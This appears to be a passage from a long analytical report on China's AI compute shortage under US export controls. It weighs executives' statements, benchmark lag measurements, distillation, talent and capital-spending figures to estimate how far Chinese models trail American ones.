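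Some of his other answers do not fit the claim that computing power explains everything. According to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), which translates selected answers, he said American labs are ahead in high-quality labelled data mainly because they started earlier. He said DeepSeek was already expanding its labelling as fast as it could, and that the limit on that pace "isn't set by money or cards" (chips). In another answer, however, he said DeepSeek could not afford as much labelling as American labs. He also complained that China spreads its resources across far too many model companies, while the United States concentrates them in about three.

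Liang was trying to raise money, which gave him a reason to stress how much computing DeepSeek lacked. But he contributed 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself, so he was not only trying to attract other people's money. DeepSeek may also have a reason to understate its stock of chips. According to Firstpost, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in mainland China and might publicly credit Huawei's chips instead. If so, the figure of 20,000 could leave out chips DeepSeek was not supposed to have.

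### Tang Jie and Lin Junyang in January 2026

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes a conference that Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Tang, Zhipu's founder, told the audience, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening." GovCon Wire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China's AI Push* takes the quotation from the Wall Street Journal.

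Tang meant the gap in model performance, according to *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking U.S*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. He warned that American companies might have stronger models they had not released, so comparisons of public models could make Chinese labs look closer than they were. This is a good reason to think the gap is larger than it appears, but not that it is growing, unless American labs are holding back more than they used to.

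His remark is believable because Zhipu's new shareholders would hardly want to hear that Chinese labs were falling behind. The company had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, as Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The warning could have helped Zhipu win state support, but Tang hedged it with "may" and gave no figures for compute.

Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American computing resources were 10 to 100 times larger than Chinese ones, according to Particle News. That is well above the ratio of about 5 between the two countries when chips are counted by user, but reasonable for a comparison between leading labs. Lin also said that Chinese companies used most of their capacity to meet daily demand, which left little for research on the next generation of models. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake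 OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%.

Lin's estimate gives the size of the gap at one date, so it cannot show whether the gap had grown. Speakers at the conference named export controls on chips and chip-making equipment as major constraints, but the summary does not attribute that view to Lin or Tang in particular.

### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent provides the best comparison over time because the same executive answered similar questions a year apart. On 13 November 2025 its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that a shortage of AI chips was slowing the growth of Tencent's cloud business. He explained that Tencent put its own needs ahead of renting chips to customers (Mo and Goh, *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*). He added that the company had enough chips for internal use, including its Hunyuan models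 (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*), so the shortage was affecting its customers.

By the third quarter of 2026 the shortage had eased. Tencent's cloud revenue growth rose to 35%, from 21% in the previous quarter, and its revenue from renting out chips grew by more than 30% in three months. These figures come from *小微日活3000万*, a Chinese technology commentator's notes on the earnings call (卫夕指北, 2026). Tencent also paid heavily in advance for computing. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments, which implies prepayments of 86 billion yuan, or almost $13 billion.

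The United States announced its rule on remote access on 16 November. Two days later, Lau called it unfortunate and said the next version of Hunyuan might take longer. Kok and colleagues quote him as saying, "It sets everyone back in China." His colleague James Mitchell said Tencent could already run models for users very effectively on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips, and that it was withdrawing from some of its prepaid computing contracts because of the recent changes.

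Tencent said on the 2025 call that it had enough chips for training but too few to rent out, while on the 2026 call it said it had capacity to sell but expected its own training to suffer. The change fits the rule well, because large overseas clusters are useful for training while domestic chips can handle much of the work of serving users. Tencent also gave up contracts it had already paid for, which is stronger evidence than a complaint.

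Lau still had reasons to emphasise the rule. Tencent's revenue had missed market expectations and its new AI products had lost 15.2 billion yuan in the quarter, so it was convenient to blame slower progress on an outside cause. He softened the warning by saying the domestic supply chain would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

Lau's prediction can be checked against Tencent's release schedule. Tencent had released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months since April, most recently on 4 November, and 卫夕指北 says the market expected the next one around the turn of the year. A long delay would support Lau's account, although models can be late for many reasons. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports the same warning about the next model.

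Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a similar warning on 19 November. He said Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032 and might reduce its capital spending, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. That target was more than ten times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Wu also said Alibaba might lower its cloud revenue growth target to between 30% and 45%, according to ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). Alibaba's AI cloud and computing revenue had grown by 53% in the latest quarter.

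Because these are cuts to ambitious plans, they are weak evidence about the chips Alibaba has now. Wu also had a commercial interest in promoting domestic chips, since Alibaba owns the chip designer T-Head. He told investors that domestic computing power was developing "faster than we expected", according to Yicai's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects most of its new AI compute after 2027 to come from T-Head. T-Head would have to produce far more chips to meet that expectation. All the T-Head chips in ChinaTalk's count would fill only about 15% of a one-gigawatt data centre, assuming the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site.

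### Huawei's claims that China has overcome the restrictions

In 2024 Huawei still described the problem as a shortage. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), proposed better system design as the solution in a speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun*. The company sounded much more confident on 27 August 2025, when board member Tao Jingwen said that hardware companies led by Huawei "should already be able to largely overcome" the American restrictions on computing, and that Chinese models were already on a par with American ones.

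Tao was speaking at a festival that Huawei's cloud business had created to promote digital services to companies, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Everyone in the audience was a potential customer. Less than two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that trouble training on Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's R2, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025).

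His own figures do not support the claim either. Tao said that Huawei had installed more than 238,000 Ascend chips in Guizhou, its largest cloud base, with a total speed of 75.8 billion billion operations a second. That is about 318 trillion operations a second per chip, close to the 16-bit speed of an Ascend 910B. If he was counting 16-bit operations, the base had about 77,000 H100e of computing power, less than 5% of what OpenAI used at the end of that year.

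On 14 November 2025, the day after Lau told investors that Tencent was short of chips, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted a surplus of computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). Huawei's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025) records that he was talking to student programmers and their coaches from more than 30 countries.

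A year later there is no sign of the surplus. Chinese chip designers have raised their prices, and Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. In the leaked transcript, Liang praises Huawei's newest system but says Huawei cannot make enough units. Because Lau and Liang buy chips, their accounts of a shortage are more credible than a chip seller's.

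Meituan's LongCat-2.0, trained on Chinese chips, supports Huawei's position better than either speech does. But Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that this rules out the Ascend 910C, which outsiders had suspected, and suggests the older 910B or a similar chip. Meituan's 50,000 chips would then be equivalent to about 17,000 H100e instead of 38,000. Meituan's admission about memory is more reliable than a slogan because the company was describing an engineering problem it had to solve.

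### Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the restrictions help Chinese chip companies. In August 2025 he told Yahoo Finance that Chinese buyers would "obviously" have their own alternatives if Nvidia was absent, and that some Chinese chip makers were having record years. Nvidia had just reported a quarter in which it sold no H20s in China. Huang estimated that the Chinese market would be worth $50 billion that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products, about four times what the company earned from the H20 in 2024.

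Huang's evidence shows that Chinese companies were gaining customers, not that China had enough compute. His two claims are also hard to reconcile, because if Chinese buyers would have spent $50 billion on Nvidia's chips, domestic suppliers were far from meeting their needs. Nvidia's tone may change, because its board has since set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls, according to Kok and colleagues.

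Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest, and argued for tighter controls in May 2026. It competes with Chinese labs for customers and with Chinese companies for rented Nvidia chips, so rules that denied them computing power would benefit it even if it was wrong about the gap. It could still be right that tighter rules would slow Chinese labs. Lau's warning about Hunyuan supports that view, and carries more weight because he wanted looser rules.

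### Whether the complaints follow the rules

Four of the seven statements came after the US tightened its controls. Liang's 2024 interview followed the October 2023 rule by nine months, and Lau's 2025 remarks came seven months after the licence requirement that stopped H20 sales. Lau and Wu spoke in 2026, within three days of the announcement on remote access. However, companies schedule earnings calls well in advance, and a Bernstein analyst opened Tencent's question session by asking about the rule, so their quick response reflects the timing of the calls more than the harm the rule did.

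The other three statements came after Washington had begun to loosen its policy. Tang and Lin spoke a month after President Trump promised China access to the H200, and Liang met his investors four months after the licensing rule that followed. Rules take time to affect a lab's stock of chips, which could explain the timing, as could Beijing's refusal to let in most H200s. Liang may also have been reacting to Mythos rather than to any rule.

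Seven statements are too few to establish a pattern, and reporters are more likely to ask about chips when the rules have just changed. A better test would compare every earnings call since 2021, including those in which nobody mentioned a shortage. Complaints about chips before October 2022 would show that the problem predated the controls.

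## Separating compute from talent, data and methods

Chinese AI models usually match the best American ones a few months later, although Chinese labs have several times less compute. The lag is a poor measure of the compute gap because better methods quickly make up for missing chips, so a short lag does not show that the gap is small or that the export controls have failed. A rough calculation suggests that doubling the compute gap would lengthen the lag by only about three months, which is less than the difference between the lags that different tests give for the same model.

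### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single score. It estimates both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

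Epoch AI's published scores for 1 December 2025 give an example:

- The best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3.
- OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, was the first American model more than a point above that, with 146.8.
- The lag was therefore about seven and a half months.

Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

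The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly, so any single measurement depends heavily on release dates. The scores are also uncertain. Qwen3-Max's confidence range runs from 139.8 to 153.2, and a score at the top of that range would have put it ahead of GPT-5, the best American model at the time.

Chinese models can lag by fewer months without being closer in ability. On 1 December 2025 the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro, was 8.7 points ahead of Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones) were on average 8 points and four months behind closed models. The difference in points had hardly changed, but the lag was much shorter because the leading models were improving faster.

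### Measurements from 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Careful measurements of that lead were less dramatic and varied a lot.

| Model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by the US government | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | British government's cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
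| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI (unofficial estimate) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2.1 in November, 3.1 in December |

The US government's figure comes from CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI then fitted a model much like the ones examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

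chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the cyber figures, finds that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and the lag was somewhat longer on multi-step simulated attacks.

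The two lower figures for Kimi K3 use indexes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with American models on the Intelligence Index, which emphasises coding and other practical work, then estimated K3's ECI score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the newer Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

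Stanford's AI Index, cited by Jin and colleagues, covers an earlier period and found that closed models' lead over open-weight models shrank from 8% to 1.7% on some tests. This gap is a less precise measure of China's position, because American companies such as Meta also released leading open-weight models in those years.

### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

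Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. The Decoder reports that people comparing web pages built by different models preferred K3's to those of every other model. K3 was rated 1,679 and Anthropic's Fable 5 was rated 1,631, which on the usual scale means K3 would win about 57% of direct comparisons between the two. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90%.

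The British and American institutes also tested K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Neither institute converted this gap into a lag in months.

Changing an index can change a model's ranking within days. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index when it launched in October. Three days after that report, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index in which private tests or hidden answers made up 60% of the score. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 11 points below GPT-6 Astra and 12 below the leader, Claude Opus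 5.5. On the previous version, the best open-weight model had been 3 points behind the leader.

No fixed set of tests can solve this problem for long. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so it is a mistake to judge every generation of models by the same set. Old tests become too easy and no longer distinguish the best models, which makes a follower look as if it has caught up.

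A June 2026 forecast shows the risk of trusting one index. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the open-weight lag would reach zero on that date. He was sceptical of the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on the Progress Index, up from 64 days when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier.

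American labs also have models that the public cannot use. Scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not release Fable 5, which has about the same estimated ability, until June. A comparison of public models would therefore miss about three and a half months of Anthropic's lead at that level. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, so those months cannot simply be added to the lag between public models. Scaling01 expected Chinese labs to match Mythos Preview roughly nine to 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

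The lag in 2026 was probably between three and eight months. It was probably closer to eight for hard mathematics, science and cyber security, and closer to three for everyday coding.

### What a simple model predicts

By the end of 2025 the United States had about five times as much compute as Chinese companies used, and the best-equipped American labs had a much larger advantage over some Chinese labs. A lag of a few months seems too short for gaps this large. But labs also learn to get more from each chip, so what matters is the product of the two:

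effective compute = compute × efficiency

Efficiency here means how much ability a lab gets from a given number of operations. A lab with a tenth of a rival's compute can match the rival's current model once its own methods are ten times as efficient as the ones the rival used. If both labs' methods improve at the same steady rate, and the follower's compute stays constant, the wait is:

months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency)

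With efficiency growing sixfold a year:

- Fivefold gap: 12 × 1.61 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 11 months.
- Tenfold gap: 12 × 2.30 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 15 months.

The sixfold rate is an assumption, and the evidence for any particular rate is rough. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 scored higher with about a ninth as many, which implies that training efficiency grew at least threefold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as Gemma 3 less than nine months before it, and comparing those two models gives a rate of about thirtyfold a year. The thirtyfold figure rests on a speculative estimate of Claude's training compute. Google also trained Gemma 3 partly on a larger model's outputs.

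Copying shortens the wait because the follower does not have to discover everything itself. Suppose a lab working alone could improve its efficiency only threefold a year because it has fewer chips for experiments, but could match the leader's sixfold rate by copying. The follower also keeps getting more chips, and the last row of the table assumes its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as the world total.

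| The follower's position | Fivefold gap | Tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its own methods, with constant compute | 18 months | 25 months |
| Copies methods, with constant compute | 11 months | 15 months |
| Copies methods, with growing compute | 6.5 months | 9 months |

If the follower takes three months to copy a method, the times in the last row rise by almost two months.

Even with no special Chinese advantage, a fivefold compute gap produces a lag of 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's average of seven. The match is partly luck, since different growth rates would give a different lag, but it shows that a large compute gap and a short lag can easily coexist.

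A steady lag is weak evidence that the compute gap has been steady. By the same calculation, if the gap had doubled from fivefold to tenfold under the controls, the lag would have grown only from 6.5 months to about nine. That increase is smaller than the six-month difference between the lag estimates from DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's for a single model.

DeepSeek fits the model less well. Its founder, Liang, said in a leaked transcript that it had about 20,000 H100-class chips in May 2026, one eighty-seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The last row's assumptions would put DeepSeek about 18 months behind. Liang estimated 12 to 18 months, but CAISI measured a gap of eight months. DeepSeek may have more chips than the transcript suggests, or it may get more out of them in ways the model doesn't account for.

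### Methods

Labs learn from rivals' papers, from gossip and from seeing that something can be done. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

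Chinese labs also invent their own methods. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the record of a conversation that a model keeps in memory, so each chip can serve more users. DeepSeek also developed group relative policy optimisation, which trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question, so no second model is needed to judge them. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute may encourage labs to take risks on new methods like these, because a failed idea wastes more resources when the training run is larger.

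Epoch AI still doubts that Chinese labs innovate faster overall. Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, and large labs can run more experiments. Ideas also spread in both directions, so an American lab can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same techniques with far more chips.

Epoch AI points out that if both sides gain equally from a method, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. That is a good argument against Chinese labs catching up, but it is consistent with a short lag, because shared methods keep both sides' efficiency growing at the same rate and so hold the lag steady. Without copying, a follower improving threefold a year against a leader's sixfold would lose half its relative strength every year, and the lag would keep growing. Chinese models have not fallen behind in that way since 2023, so either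 Chinese labs' methods have roughly kept pace or their compute has grown faster than that of US labs.

Direct claims about relative efficiency are hard to trust. In 2024 Liang described a fourfold disadvantage, but in a later leaked claim he said comparable results took a twentieth of the compute. Together, these claims would mean an eightyfold relative improvement in two years, though he may have been comparing different things.

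### Distillation

Distillation gives the follower a benefit that the leader does not share. The follower has a stronger model solve many problems, then trains its own model to produce similar answers.

DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI reports that a version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, although R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. On GPQA-Diamond, the small model scored only 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Evidence from one narrow test can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

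Across a broader range of abilities, Epoch AI estimates with low confidence that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size while using one-sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers made other improvements at the same time, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case.

If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a tenfold compute gap would shrink to an effective gap of 3.3. With copied methods and growing compute, the lag would then fall from about nine months to five. The same saving applied to a fivefold gap would produce a lag of two months. The observed lag could therefore reflect a fivefold gap with little distillation or a tenfold gap with a lot of it.

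Chinese labs probably use distillation, but nobody outside them knows how much it helps. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. That is only 0.3% of the 35 trillion tokens Meituan used for LongCat-2.0, so it could greatly improve the last stages of training but is too little to replace pretraining.

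The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, and The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support him. K3 never achieved full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Distillation could explain this gap. Public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a lab that copied their answers would learn less about hacking. But K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, where no such safeguards apply, and a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning could explain both results.

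Distillation makes model performance an even worse guide to Chinese compute. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, K3's scores partly reflect chips that Anthropic used. An American lab could limit distillation by keeping its best models private. A lab that distills another's model would still need to do its own reinforcement learning, because good reasoning depends on practice as well as imitation.

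### Engineers

American labs pay researchers more than Chinese labs do. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of the reason.

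This makes the short lag harder to explain, unless Chinese labs still have enough excellent people despite the losses, as they evidently do. Amazon is one of the five largest American owners of AI compute, but Raschka found that its Ergo model was 177 days behind the frontier on the Progress Index on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro. Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro, when it came out, also ranked above Meta's Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index.

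These comparisons are not entirely fair, because Amazon rents many of its chips to other companies and Ergo may not be its strongest model. But the same pattern appears in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 90 times as many as R1, yet the two models scored about the same on the ECI. A better team can outperform one with more chips, at least for one generation of models.

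Researchers who change jobs also carry methods with them. Some move from labs with plenty of compute to labs with less, and others do the reverse. Without counts of these moves between American and Chinese labs, nobody can say how much they shorten the lag.

### Data and benchmark tuning

The lag is shortest where good training data are freely available. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, predicted that these models would stay close to the frontier in coding, because GitHub hosts vast amounts of public code and a computer can check whether a program works. A lab can therefore give its model large numbers of practice problems and grade the answers automatically.

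K3.1 Pro's results fit this explanation well. In October it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis measured. But it scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

American labs may have an advantage in private data. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that these labs learn where their models fail from professional users around the world, which helps them improve the models and attract more such users. This is plausible for coding agents, but the commentary gives no measurements. If the argument is right, the advantage depends partly on chips, because labs need chips to serve those users.

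Labs can also tune a model to the tests that outsiders are likely to notice. The six-month difference between DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro and CAISI's gives a rough upper limit on this effect, because some of the difference must come from CAISI testing more cyber security and abstract reasoning.

Moonshot also had a reason to choose favourable tests for Kimi K3's launch. Of the 35 benchmarks it reported, 24 covered vision or agents and none covered cyber security or very long documents, according to scaling01. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but beat Fable 5 on only 12. American companies choose their launch benchmarks too, so the best check is a private test that no developer has seen.

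Artificial Analysis changed the subjects in its Intelligence Index at the same time as it increased the share of private tests, so the fall of open-weight models on the new version may reflect tuning to public tests, the change in subjects, or both. To separate the two effects, someone would have to write new private questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones and see which models' scores fell most.

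### American compute divided among many companies

The national compute ratio would exaggerate the American advantage if compute were spread more thinly among companies in the US than in China. OpenAI, the largest user among the AI labs, had about 12% of US compute at the end of 2025, and its competitors were running many of the same experiments on their own chips.

This explains the short lag only if a leading Chinese lab has a larger share of Chinese compute than OpenAI has of US compute. A lab with 12% of the compute that Chinese companies use would have about 340,000 H100 equivalents, and OpenAI would have five times as much, the same as the national ratio. DeepSeek's reported 20,000 chips are less than 1% of the Chinese total, which fits Liang's complaint that China spreads its resources too thinly. ByteDance or Alibaba may have a much larger share than DeepSeek, but neither publishes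 how many chips its AI researchers use.

Both countries also use many chips for purposes other than building models, so the division of compute among companies and uses probably doesn't explain why Chinese models are so close to US models.

### Why the factors cannot be subtracted

It would be convenient to measure the total gap in ability, remove the parts due to talent, data and methods, and attribute the rest to compute. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and uses it three times as efficiently, so its effective compute is 30 times larger. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be worked out with logarithms:

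- Compute: ln 10 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 68%.
- Efficiency: ln 3 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 32%.

But the leader may have found its better methods by running experiments that the follower lacked the compute to run. If half of the efficiency advantage came from those experiments, compute accounted for 84% of the gap.

Labs spend most of their research compute on experiments, so losing chips could greatly slow their progress on methods. Suppose export controls halved a lab's chips, and its methods then improved fivefold a year instead of sixfold. After two years, its methods would have improved 25-fold instead of 36-fold, and its effective compute would be 0.5 × 25 ÷ 36, or about 35% of what it would have been without the controls. An analyst who treated methods as a separate factor would count only the lost chips and underestimate the harm.

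Compute also affects where researchers work. Epoch AI notes that many move from universities, which have few chips, to companies that have plenty. Researchers who want to test ideas on large models have good reason to prefer labs that can run the tests. Some of the American advantage in talent may therefore result from the advantage in compute, although higher pay and earlier success also attract people.

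A shortage of compute can also push researchers towards methods that need less of it. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese AI research shifted towards topics that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. They measured China's emphasis on each topic relative to other countries, and describe the result as an association. Demand for cheap AI could have produced the same shift without the controls. Most of these topics also concern adapting or running a finished model, so they would help a company serve users more than they would help it train a rival to GPT-6 Astra.

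If scarcity did make Chinese labs more efficient, the controls caused part of their progress in methods. Subtracting all of that progress would therefore exaggerate the harm the controls did. An estimate would understate the harm if it ignored the experiments that labs could not run for lack of compute. Nobody has measured the efficiency gains or the lost experiments well enough to know which effect is larger.

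Compute and methods will likely become more closely linked as AI does more of the research. A lab with more chips can run more copies of its best model to write code and test ideas, so its efficiency may grow faster than a rival's. Epoch AI thought in April that these gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Chinese models could then fall further behind even if the compute gap stayed the same.

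## What China would have had without the restrictions

The restrictions probably made the compute gap wider than it would otherwise have been, but nobody has measured by how much. The simplest calculation gives a gap 1.6 times as wide, and reasonable changes to its assumptions give anything from almost no effect to a gap about 3 times as wide. Most of the uncertainty is about how much Chinese companies would have spent and how many chips would have been available to them.

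### American and Chinese capital spending

American companies have raised their spending so fast that they would probably have pulled ahead of Chinese ones even without the export controls. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending (money for lasting assets such as buildings and chips) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, nearly three times their 2024 total.

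The table compares them with Alibaba and Tencent, whose spending Ganglani reports. The 2025 figures are calculated from the 2026 figures and the growth rates, using 2026 exchange rates.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American companies | $114 billion | $210 billion | 84% |
| Alibaba | $4.7 billion | $7.5 billion | 60% |
| Tencent | $1.9 billion | $12.2 billion | 527% |
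| Ratio of American to Chinese spending | 17 | 11 | |

The ratio is too high in both years because it leaves out ByteDance and Baidu. In December 2025 McGuire put American data-centre investment at seven times China's, and cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that it would reach nine times by 2027 while Chinese spending stayed largely flat. Alibaba and Tencent have since tripled their combined spending in a year, so the forecast of flat Chinese spending already looks wrong. But part of that increase comes from the timing of payments. Tencent's payments were abnormally high in the second and third quarters because it was signing long-term contracts, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

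All these figures come from after October 2022. The best guide to the earlier balance is China's share of Nvidia's revenue, which was 20% to 25% before the controls, according to McGuire. That share covers all Nvidia's products, not only AI chips. By the H20 period, China accounted for only about 13% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, so Nvidia's other customers went from spending three or four times as much as Chinese customers to almost seven times as much.

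McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get chips. Tencent's experience supports this view. In the quarter when it spent only $1.9 billion, its president told investors that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business. A year later, it spent six times as much.

But a shortage of chips cannot explain the whole difference. Alibaba and Tencent had combined revenue of about $71.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if they had put all of it into data centres, they would have spent only a third as much as the four American companies.

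### The price-and-spending calculation

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, cites reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without the restrictions.

gap in new compute = ratio of spending × ratio of prices

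- Without the restrictions: 4 × 1 = 4.
- With the restrictions: 4 × 1.6 = 6.4.

On these numbers, the restrictions made the gap 1.6 times as wide, and Chinese companies bought 37.5% less compute than they otherwise would have. The AI Futures Project does not do this multiplication itself. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, a ratio of 5, and it expects the ratio to stay about the same through 2027. The 6.4 ratio applies only to new purchases, so it would take time to change the ratio of total chips held.

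The project does not explain how it arrived at 60%, but the prices Chinese buyers have paid provide a rough check. The quantities below are ChinaTalk's estimates for each source of Chinese compute. For Chinese chips, the table uses the price Huawei quoted for the Ascend 950DT in autumn 2026. It assumes that AMD's MI308X cost as much as the H20 and that Chinese companies paid ordinary prices to rent compute abroad.

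| Source of compute | Million H100e | Price per H100e (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 and MI308X | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| Other legal American chips | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| Chinese chips | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| Weighted average | | 1.8 |

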